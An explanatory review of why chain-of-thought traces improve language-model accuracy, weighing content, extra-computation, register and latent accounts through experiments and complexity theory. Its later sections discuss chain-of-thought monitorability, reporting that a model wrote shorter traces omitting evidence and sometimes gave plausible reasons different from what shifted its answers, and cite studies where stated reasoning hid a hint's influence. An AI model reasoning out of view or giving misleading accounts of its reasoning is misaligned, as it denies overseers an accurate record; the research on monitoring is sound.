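# Do Reasoning Traces Reflect Computation or Imitate the Style of Explanation?

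## What a reasoning trace is, and four accounts of why it helps

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. On mathematics, logic puzzles, programming and many other kinds of problem, a model gets more answers right when it writes a trace than when it answers straight away. Researchers agree on this gain but not on its cause. The written steps may carry out a serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. They may also work by imitation, where text that looks like a textbook or a worked solution leads the model to continue as such documents usually do, with a correct answer. The cause affects how far people can trust a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and some safety monitoring already relies on reading traces.

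### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). One run of that computation is called a forward pass. The text enters as lists of numbers, a fixed stack of layers transforms them in sequence, and the last layer produces the probabilities. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute are called activations, or hidden states. A sampling program then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer text.

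A model has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. If it must answer with its next token, it has only one pass through those layers to work out the answer. Writing a hundred tokens first gives it a hundred more passes, each of which takes in the tokens already written and can also draw on the hidden states computed at earlier positions. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, describe this as a change in what the answer depends on. Instead of P(A | Q), the probability of answer A given question Q, the model computes P(A | Q, s_1, …, s_k), where s_1, …, s_k are the steps it has written. Disagreements about traces are about what these steps contribute.

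### From prompts to reasoning models

Reasoning traces began as a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight solved problems before the question, each with its working written out before the answer. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, imitated the format. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures reproduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps.

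Kojima and colleagues dropped the solved examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model continue, and then fed the question and trace back with a phrase asking for the answer. With this method, the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems. Of the sixteen openings they compared, "First," reached 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, slightly below using no phrase. The opening changes everything the model writes afterwards, and a continuation of "First," contains calculations as well as textbook phrasing. So although "First," contains no information about the problem, its result doesn't prove that style causes the gain, and it fits any of the accounts below. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

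A reasoning model needs no such prompt because its developers have trained it to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. By May 2026, one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

Developers build such models with a few standard methods. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as worked solutions. Reinforcement learning has the model produce many attempts and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Distillation trains one model on text that another model wrote.

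*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The first model, R1-Zero, was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting the trace between the right tags, but not for the steps themselves. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training weighted each attempt by how far its reward r_i was above or below the group's average: (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned on thousands of conversational traces and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. So R1's traces look like explanations partly because DeepSeek chose to make them readable.

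OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. Much of the evidence on traces therefore comes from open models, often smaller ones. The researchers the magazine interviewed acknowledged that the limitations found in these models may not apply to the newest commercial systems.

### Register, and the register of explanation

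*Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a language "variety associated with a particular situation of use". To describe a register, a linguist describes the situation, counts the words and structures that are unusually common in it, and explains why the situation makes them common. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other, while a news report has few of these because its writer is addressing nobody in particular. The book uses "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period and don't serve a function in the situation.

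Register can be measured. Douglas Biber's 1988 framework tracks 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and groups those that tend to occur together into six dimensions, one of which runs from involved, conversational text to dense, informational text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) applies this framework to the output of language models. The web pages that models learn from also vary in register. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort such pages into categories such as instructions, discussion forums, opinion and song lyrics, trained a small model on each category, and found that the models' scores on standard tests differed markedly.

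The register relevant to traces is explanation, in which a writer shows somebody how to reach an answer. The writer restates the problem, orders the steps with "first" and "next", introduces results with "so" or "therefore", and checks the work at the end. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) likens traces to what a tutor might say to a student. The long traces of reasoning models also contain signs of thinking aloud, especially "wait". DeepSeek published a passage in which R1-Zero broke off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

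Later work suggests that the word "wait" matters less than it seemed. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training histories of open models. In OLMo-3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of training and 4.03 times after the next, whose data included reasoning traces. They also examined 18 models that had gone straight into reinforcement learning from a starting point where the word almost never appeared. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 models "wait" stayed below 0.05 times per thousand tokens. A model can evidently get most of the benefit without using the word. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found "wait" and "but" among the most common sentence openings both before and after a model had settled on its answer, so even when "wait" does appear, it is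 a poor guide to what the model is doing.

None of this rules out the register as a whole as the source of the gain, since a model that never writes "wait" may still write like a textbook. But Biber and Conrad's definition makes this account harder to establish, because it holds that a register's features serve a function. Checking a sum, for example, is typical of explanation and can also catch errors. Anyone who credits the register with the gain has to show that the form helps even when it doesn't serve its function.

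### Why a trace helps, and whether it is true

Two questions about traces are easy to confuse: why writing a trace raises accuracy, and whether the trace describes what actually produced the answer, which researchers call its faithfulness. A trace can raise accuracy without being faithful, and vice versa.

Suppose a model writes "carry the one" while its layers compute the sum in a different way. The written sum is correct and the next step can use it, so the trace raises accuracy even though it misdescribes the method. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises experiments that show a milder mismatch, in which a prompt hinted at a wrong answer and the model's answer shifted, but its stated reasoning did not change to reflect the hint. Such a model may still do better across a whole test with traces than without them.

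Conversely, a trace can be accurate without improving the answer, as on an easy problem. A model that can multiply and subtract within one forward pass might write out exactly the operations it performed, but it would answer just as well without the text. Wei and colleagues found that traces produced very small or negative gains on word problems needing only one step, though those traces may have been perfectly accurate.

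The trace comes before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this order does not make it the cause. The model may have settled on its answer before writing the first step, which would make the reasoning post hoc. A post hoc trace could still be a true report of the computation, and a trace that is not post hoc could still be false, though in fewer ways. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns against assuming that a trace explains the computation because it improves performance. Traces often improve performance and also give an impression of transparency that can mislead.

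### Four accounts of the gain

On the content account, traces help because the model reads back and uses the intermediate results it has written, so the trace serves as external memory. Once it has written "36", the model doesn't need to hold that number in its hidden states or compute it again. A step used this way is load-bearing, meaning that altering or removing it changes the final answer, while a decorative step can be removed without changing the answer.

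The extra-computation account attributes the gain to the additional forward passes, regardless of the tokens' content. If this account is the full explanation, a row of dots should help as much as a proof of the same length. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes written tokens as external memory. It also suggests that the content of the steps may matter less than the computing time they provide, based on cases where a meaningless trace left the internal process intact.

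Wang and Reid (2026) tested these two accounts against each other in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They sampled a model many times on the same question and paired a short trace with a longer one that followed the same plan, so both were the model's own writing. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace scored half a percentage point lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which is effectively no difference. Where extra length did help, the extra tokens contained checks. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any family of models. This counts against a pure extra-computation account, but both traces in each pair were complete solutions, so the comparison tests whether padding a solution helps, not whether having a trace helps.

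A second experiment was evidence against a narrow content account, in which traces help only by storing numbers. Wang and Reid rewrote traces in terse and wordy versions and replaced every number with a placeholder. On this account, the wordy version should have lost its small advantage. Instead, the advantage grew on four arithmetic benchmarks, by a median factor of about three. Filler of the same length produced none of it. Wang and Reid conclude that neither account is enough alone.

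According to the register account, explanatory text steers the model towards the kind of document in which correct answers follow. Shao and Cheng defend a strong form of this account, arguing that "step by step" recalls worked solutions in the training data and that the model reproduces their form, which is correlated with correct answers. They predict that a model which adds three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying procedure will fail in a radically unfamiliar notation. Their argument is theoretical, and they ran no experiments. Their formula is also compatible with the rival account, because each written step enters the context and changes the probability of the next, and it could do so through the number it contains just as well as through its form. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who objects to calling these tokens reasoning at all, takes a related view in Quanta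 Magazine. He calls them "mumblings" that add something useful to the context, much as muttering can jog a person's memory.

According to the latent account, reasoning happens in the model's hidden states, and the trace reflects only part of it. Wang (2026) proposes this view as the field's default in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Testing it requires examining the model's activations, which researchers can do with probes or steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as a running total, from the activations. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

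These accounts can all be true at once. For example, a textbook phrase may lead a model to write out a multiplication, and the product may then serve as memory for the subtraction that follows. The extra forward passes may also let the model make a check it doesn't write down, while the closing "therefore" may have no effect on the answer. How much each account explains may also differ between models and between tasks.

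### One problem, five traces

A small problem shows where the accounts differ. There are 3 boxes of 12 pens each, and 7 pens are broken. How many are good? The answer is 36 − 7 = 29. Suppose a model often gets this wrong without a trace. An experimenter gives it one of five traces and then asks for the answer. Each trace stops before the result so that the model cannot copy it.

| Trace | Text the experimenter supplies |
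|---|---|
| Worked solution | There are 3 boxes with 12 pens in each, so there are 3 × 12 = 36 pens. Of these, 7 are broken. Therefore we subtract 7 from 36. |
| Same steps, casual register | ok 3 boxes w 12 each thats 36 pens lol, 7 r busted so take 7 off 36 |
| Explanatory phrases only | Let us work through this carefully. First, we identify what the question asks. Next, we combine the given quantities. Therefore, having checked each step, we can state the result. |
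| Dots | A row of dots with as many tokens as the worked solution |
| One wrong number | There are 3 boxes with 12 pens in each, so there are 3 × 12 = 35 pens. Of these, 7 are broken. Therefore we subtract 7 from 35. |

Each account, taken in its pure form and as the only thing at work, gives a different set of expectations.

| Trace | Content | Extra computation | Register | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
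| Worked solution | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Same steps, casual register | 29 | 29, if the length is similar | Less reliable than the worked solution | 29; wording matters little |
| Explanatory phrases only | No better than no trace | As good as the worked solution | Nearly as good as the worked solution | 29 if the hidden states can finish the sum unaided |
| Dots | No better than no trace | As good as the worked solution | No better than no trace | 29 if the hidden states can finish the sum unaided |
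| One wrong number | 28 | 29 | 29, since the form is intact | More often 29 than 28 |

The casual version is the most direct test of content against register, because it keeps every number but drops the textbook style. The version with the wrong number, 35 for 3 × 12, isolates content, because only the content account would lead us to expect an answer of 28. An answer of 29 is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the line, or it may have read it and corrected the error, which would mean it did use what was written.

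Wei and colleagues ran early versions of some of these tests in 2022. Prompts that led the model to write dots before its answer did about as well as prompts with no trace. Worked examples in a terser style still beat the no-trace baseline by a large margin. When the worked examples gave the reasoning after the answer, the gain disappeared, so explanatory prose in the prompt is not enough to produce it. The register account fits that result only if the gain comes from explanatory text that the model itself writes before the answer.

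A supplied trace also differs from what the model would have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid compared 335 wordy rewrites with what the target model would have produced. The first token never matched, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt. A model may do badly with a row of dots because it has never seen one in that position, not because dots are useless in principle. Unfamiliarity may also affect the results for the casual version.

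The latent and extra-computation accounts are hard to tell apart by editing text. Both allow the model to reach 29 from dots, and both predict that the false 35 will have little effect. Their predictions about the model's internals differ. If the latent account is right, a probe should often find 29 in the activations before it appears in the text, and steering should be able to change the answer without changing the written steps.

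An experiment to compare these accounts needs questions that the model cannot answer in a single pass. A current model answers the pen question without writing anything first, so it would reach 29 whether the trace was a worked solution, empty phrases or a row of dots, and the result would not distinguish the accounts.

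## What theory says written steps can add

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time, memory or circuitry they require. In recent years, researchers have used it to prove limits on what a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can compute in a single pass before it writes anything.

### Why one token allows only so many dependent steps

A transformer layer updates the hidden states at every position in the text at once. Attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the mixture. Layer 5 can use anything that layer 4 computed at the same position or an earlier one, but nothing that layer 5 or layer 6 computed at other positions. A computation that depends on another's result therefore has to happen in a later layer. With L layers, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between the question and the next token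 is proportional to L. A longer question adds positions, and so more parallel computation, but it doesn't add layers.

Writing a token lengthens the chain of serial computations a transformer can perform. The last layer's output determines the token, and the token enters the first layer on the next pass, so that pass can build on a result that took every layer to compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give the intuition that depth caps the number of serial computations without a trace, and that T written steps raise the cap to T. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, but in an ordinary transformer tokens are the only route from the last layer back to the first.

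### The theorems

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit made of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates when the number of levels is fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. TC⁰ also allows MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count and to add long lists of numbers.

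Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this computational power changes with the number of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Addition modulo a number |
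| About log n | Only problems in L, solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory | Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this helps |
| About n | Every regular language, meaning anything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise | Tracking objects through swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Finding out whether a path links two points in a directed graph |

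The general result covers any number of steps t(n):

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can decide within that much time or memory. Both inclusions assume that the model stores numbers with about log(n + t(n)) bits of precision. The left one, which guarantees that steps help, also needs three idealisations: each attention head spreads its weight evenly over some set of positions and ignores the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and a layer may normalise a chosen part of its input. The limits on the right hold without these idealisations.

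To prove the left inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, writing one token for each machine step. Each token records the machine's state, what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The next step depends on what is on the tape at the machine's current location. The transformer adds up the earlier movements to get that location, then searches for the most recent token that records a write there. But attention computes averages, so at position i the model gets x/i instead of the sum x. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a vector they call the layer-norm hash, φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y). The hash is the same for (x/i, 1/i) as for (x, 1), and two such vectors have an inner product of 1 exactly when their x values match. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which collects results of this kind, describes the same strategy and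 notes that with an unlimited trace a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

In the simulation, the text serves as memory that the model reads back, as the content account describes. The trace in the proof is a log of machine states and looks nothing like a textbook.

Li and colleagues instead fix the precision at a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. They find that a transformer without a trace can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a strictly smaller class than TC⁰. With T written steps, and hidden states whose width grows like log n, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. With only logarithmically many steps, it stays within AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal also credit a narrower result to Feng and colleagues (2023), who showed that a trace lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one.

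Many of the separations in these theorems rest on claims that nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any given length, a large enough transformer could answer without writing intermediate steps. Recent work keeps much of the idealisation, and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still assumes evenly spread attention and a precision that grows with the length of the text.

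### Five objects and a series of swaps

Objects A to E start in positions 1 to 5. Each step swaps the objects in two positions, and the task is to give the final order.

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | C D E A B |

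A model that writes the right-hand column needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce each new line, so the network depth it needs doesn't grow with the number of swaps. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, which gives it 1,200 cases to learn.

A model that must answer at once has to combine the swaps inside its layers. If it handles one swap per layer, L layers can handle only L swaps. It can go faster by combining the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, and then combining the results. For example, swaps 1 and 2 together send the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1. The model can work that out while it combines swaps 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Six swaps then take three rounds, and n swaps take about log₂ n, so twenty rounds would cover a million. If the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for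 every length of list, but a 100-layer model could still handle 101 swaps if it learned the faster method, which training may not teach it.

With four objects or fewer, the problem breaks down into counting problems that a shallow circuit can solve. Five is the smallest number for which this fails, which is why theorists like the example. Some other tasks have no known shortcut like the pairing method, such as iterated squaring, where each result is the input to the next squaring, and the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit.

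Li and colleagues trained transformers on these two tasks and two others, permutations and modular addition, with and without written steps. Modular addition, which lies in TC⁰, needed little depth. On the other three tasks, models without written steps needed very many layers or failed, while models with written steps succeeded above a small threshold depth. The experiment confirms that the depth limit has practical effects, but because each model was trained on large amounts of synthetic data for a single task, it doesn't establish how often the limit affects a general-purpose model.

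*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests this on broader models. Writing a trace improved object tracking in twelve of the thirteen models that could run with or without one. On exact counting, where every step changes a number that the context never records, the median effect was zero. The paper's explanation is that a trace can replace internal state only when the state can be named. Depth theory alone wouldn't have predicted the difference, since a shallow circuit can add up a list of changes in parallel. The models' counting failures seem to come from what they have learned.

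### Why dots add width and not depth

Suppose the model writes dots in place of the swap table's right-hand column. The dots are the same whatever the swaps were, so an experimenter could add them all to the question in advance and run the whole text through the layers at once. The dots therefore carry no result from the last layer back to the first, and the longest chain of dependent operations stays the same length as without them.

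Filler tokens such as dots add width, because each extra position has its own hidden states, which the model can use to work on part of the problem. For example, to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, a model can check each of the roughly n³/6 triples independently, so the checking could be divided among the extra positions. The dots make the circuit bigger, but it stays within TC⁰ as long as their number is polynomial in n. Filler tokens may therefore help with problems that split into many independent parts, but if the usual conjectures hold, they cannot make a fixed-depth model track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps. The extra-computation account could thus be right about some tasks and wrong about others.

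The same argument applies to stock phrases. If a model would write "Let us work through this carefully" for any problem, the phrase carries no intermediate result back to the model's first layer. Such phrases cannot supply the extra depth that a long serial problem requires, but they could still help indirectly by leading the model to write lines that do contain results.

A trace can be necessary for the computation without being readable, or faithful in any sense useful to a human reader. The theorems require only that the tokens vary with what the model has computed, so a private code in which "the" stood for B E D C A would work as well as the letters themselves.

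*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) turns the depth argument into a limit on accuracy. A trace is shallow if a fixed-depth computation could have produced all of it in one go, and s is the best accuracy such a computation can reach on the task. If a model's traces are shallow on all but a fraction λ of inputs, its accuracy is at most s + λ. For example, if s is 60% and a model scores 90%, its traces must contain serial work on at least 30% of inputs. Models trained to do the steps silently can't exceed s either, because they still answer in one pass. Training a model to compress serial work into a handful of tokens or a few rounds of hidden computation doesn't get around the limit.

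### A theory that needs no extra depth

Depth explains why traces help with long chains of steps, but a trace may also help with short ones. "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes two lookups, far fewer than a large model has layers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to propose that the benefit comes from the structure of the training data. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital, and the page on the capital describes its climate, but the country's page rarely mentions the capital's climate. A model trained on such text learns both links but gets little practice at going directly from the country to its capital's climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets the model use the link between Paris and its climate, which it learned in training.

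Their mathematical model is a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before. The learner sees only neighbouring pairs. If A, B and C are consecutive, it never sees A with C, but it can go through B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

Prystawski and colleagues consider a learner q that minimises H(p, q) + H(u, q), where H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly q predicts data from another distribution. The first term rewards fitting the training data p, and the second pulls every estimate towards the even odds of the uniform distribution u. For neighbouring variables, the best estimate is a mixture of the true probability and even odds. For variables that never occur together, the training data contain no evidence, so the best direct estimate is even odds. Estimating through the intermediate variables instead gives a mixture with weight λ on the true probability,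 where λ is between 0 and 1. Its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, so it is smaller unless even odds happen to be correct.

Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and B copies A and C copies B, each with probability 0.9. The true chance that C is 1 when A is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but the direct estimate is 0.5. If the pull towards even odds has lowered the learned probability for each link from 0.9 to 0.8, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is still wrong but less than half as far off. The advantage shrinks over a longer chain, because every link adds its own error.

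To test the idea on transformers, Prystawski and colleagues generated Bayes nets, networks of variables whose links stand for direct influence. Each had 100 two-valued variables and 100 random links. They kept ten networks in which some unlinked pairs depended strongly on each other, and held 25 such pairs per network out of the training data. The training text was a million samples per network, with lines like "X42=1". In the local condition, each sample contained only variables close together in the network, and left some of those out. The trained model then estimated one variable of a held-out pair from the other in three ways: directly, after writing the ideal intermediate variables, and after generating variables freely.

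Writing out intermediate variables improved the estimates only when the training samples were local. The model's own choice of variables helped about as much as the ideal choice. Training on local samples and writing out the steps required much less data than training on samples that included every variable.

This experiment is useful for the dispute about register mainly because its text is so bare. Traces made of lines like "X42=1", with no "therefore" and no tutor's voice, still helped. Extra passes can't explain the gain, because models trained on non-local samples also wrote intermediate variables and gained nothing. The value of a relevant variable helped, as on the content account, though here it made up for a gap in what the model had learned rather than a shortage of layers. Both this explanation and the register account hold that text moves the model into a context where its training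 makes the right continuation likely, but in Prystawski and colleagues' version the text does this by stating a fact. The networks are artificial, and whether web pages and books have the same local structure is a question about training corpora.

### Imitation and computation

Shao and Cheng put the imitation view most bluntly. They compare writing a trace to behavioural cloning, as when a robot arm learns to weld by copying a human's movements without learning any metallurgy. They also set a high bar for "true reasoning", which must combine known concepts in new ways, manipulate abstract symbols, understand causes, notice and correct inconsistencies, and carry over to problems structured differently from those in training. An imitator should do badly on structurally new problems, be sensitive to phrasing, and make errors that read as plausible nonsense.

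But imitating a correct derivation for a problem that is not in the training data requires working out the steps. For 417 + 386, a good imitation of the school method reads: 7 + 6 = 13, write 3 and carry 1; 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; the answer is 803. The same format fits any digits, so to get the right ones, the model has to add each column and use the carry from the one before. There are about 8 × 10²³ possible pairs of twelve-digit numbers, so nearly every such sum will be new, and the model will have no stored solution to copy. A model that has learned the 200 possible column sums (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and applies them in order is both imitating the school method and adding.

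Imitation and serial computation are compatible, and Shao and Cheng's definition doesn't separate them. A pocket calculator computes, for example, though it doesn't understand causes or notice inconsistencies. Shao and Cheng also predict that a model would fail at three-digit addition in an unknown notation because it can't derive the rules from first principles, but a person couldn't do so either without an explanation of the notation. If the prompt included that explanation, the test would be fair, and success would be evidence that the model can apply a procedure it hasn't memorised.

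Part of their position remains plausible. A model may have learned the column sums only for the kinds of number that are common in its training data, in which case its traces for unusual numbers would have the same form but be less accurate. It may also write a derivation whose steps play no part in reaching the answer. Experiments can settle both claims for particular models and tasks. The broad forecast that models would perform poorly on new problems now looks weak, because an OpenAI reasoning model has solved the unit distance problem, which had no worked solution to copy.

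Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "form". Li and colleagues also write that the form of a trace may matter as much as its content, citing the success of "Let's think step by step". By form they mean writing intermediate steps before the answer, and they attribute the benefit to serial computation. Shao and Cheng mean the familiar pattern of a worked solution. The prompt produces both the intermediate steps and the familiar pattern, so its success doesn't favor either interpretation.

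### Where the gains fall

The theories predict that traces help with different kinds of questions. If depth is the bottleneck, gains should be largest in mathematics, logic and other tasks with many dependent steps. If locality also matters, traces should help with factual questions that connect separate topics. On a simple register account, a trace should help wherever explanatory writing accompanies correct answers, as it does in history and biology textbooks.

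*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Traces gave large gains mainly on mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, models did almost as well without a trace unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps rather than planning them, and an external solver carried them out better than the models did.

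That pattern fits depth theory and counts against the simple register account, but not decisively. Full worked solutions are also most common in mathematics, so someone who credits the register could have predicted much the same pattern. Sprague and colleagues also mostly tested models that predate reasoning models and their long traces, and the pattern may have changed since. The 2026 results on tracking and counting complicate the pattern, because both tasks are symbolic and require exact bookkeeping, but only tracking reliably improved.

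### What happens when each token gets more depth

If a trace makes up for limited depth, a model with more depth per token should need to write less. Developers can add depth without adding weights by sending the hidden states through the same layers more than once, which is called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves like a 44-layer model. The theorems still apply when the number of loops is fixed, because the depth is still constant. The limit would change only if the number of loops grew with the problem.

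In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra and would make less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source said the technique was recurrent depth, according to Hashim's (2026) summary in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could copy the method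 and loop further.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring for problems that have no shortcut, where doubling a model's depth at most doubles the number of dependent steps it can perform. It is less reassuring for problems like the swaps. If a model combines the swaps in pairs, each extra round doubles the number it can handle, so going from ten rounds to twenty raises the limit from about a thousand swaps to about a million. How much a model can do without writing out steps therefore depends on both how many layers it has and what it has learned to do with them.

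Tests suggest that Astra is much better than earlier models at solving problems without a written trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had models solve competition mathematics problems this way. The institute measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra can do many more tasks without a trace than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room for written working.

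OpenAI attributes little of the resulting loss of oversight to architecture. Pachocki said that monitoring traces might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and his colleague Tomek Korbak, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, described the decline as a by-product of more intelligent models. But OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that "some architectural changes" do improve reasoning without a trace, as does lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts ordinary text better before any further training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that looping can add to the effect. If the link holds, developers will keep increasing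 what their models can do without a trace even if they never add another layer, because initial training is meant to improve prediction.

The effect on traces shows up in OpenAI's monitorability tests. A second model reads Astra's trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter traces that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap largely closed in several tests once the traces were long. It persisted in two, where a change OpenAI had made to the task shifted Astra's answers and the trace gave a different, plausible reason for them.

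OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. This suggests that tasks too long for Astra to do silently still leave traces a monitor can read, and that the danger lies mainly in tasks short enough to need no writing. The longest task that can be done silently varies by model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card*, so the September figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

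## Replacing the steps with filler or invalid reasoning

If a trace helps because of its content, accuracy should fall when something empty or false takes its place. Researchers have tried this at two points in the text. Some put filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer. Others let the model write its own trace but corrupt the solved examples that come before the question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula that keeps the two apart:

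P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

Replacing the reasoning trace with filler tests how much the answer depends on the text immediately before it. Giving the model solved examples with invalid reasoning changes the prompt instead, and the model may still write a sound trace of its own.

### Dots and pauses in small models

In early experiments, filler did not help models. Wei and colleagues found that models did no better with dots than with no reasoning trace, and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reported the same for an early Claude model. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Kshitij Sachan found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

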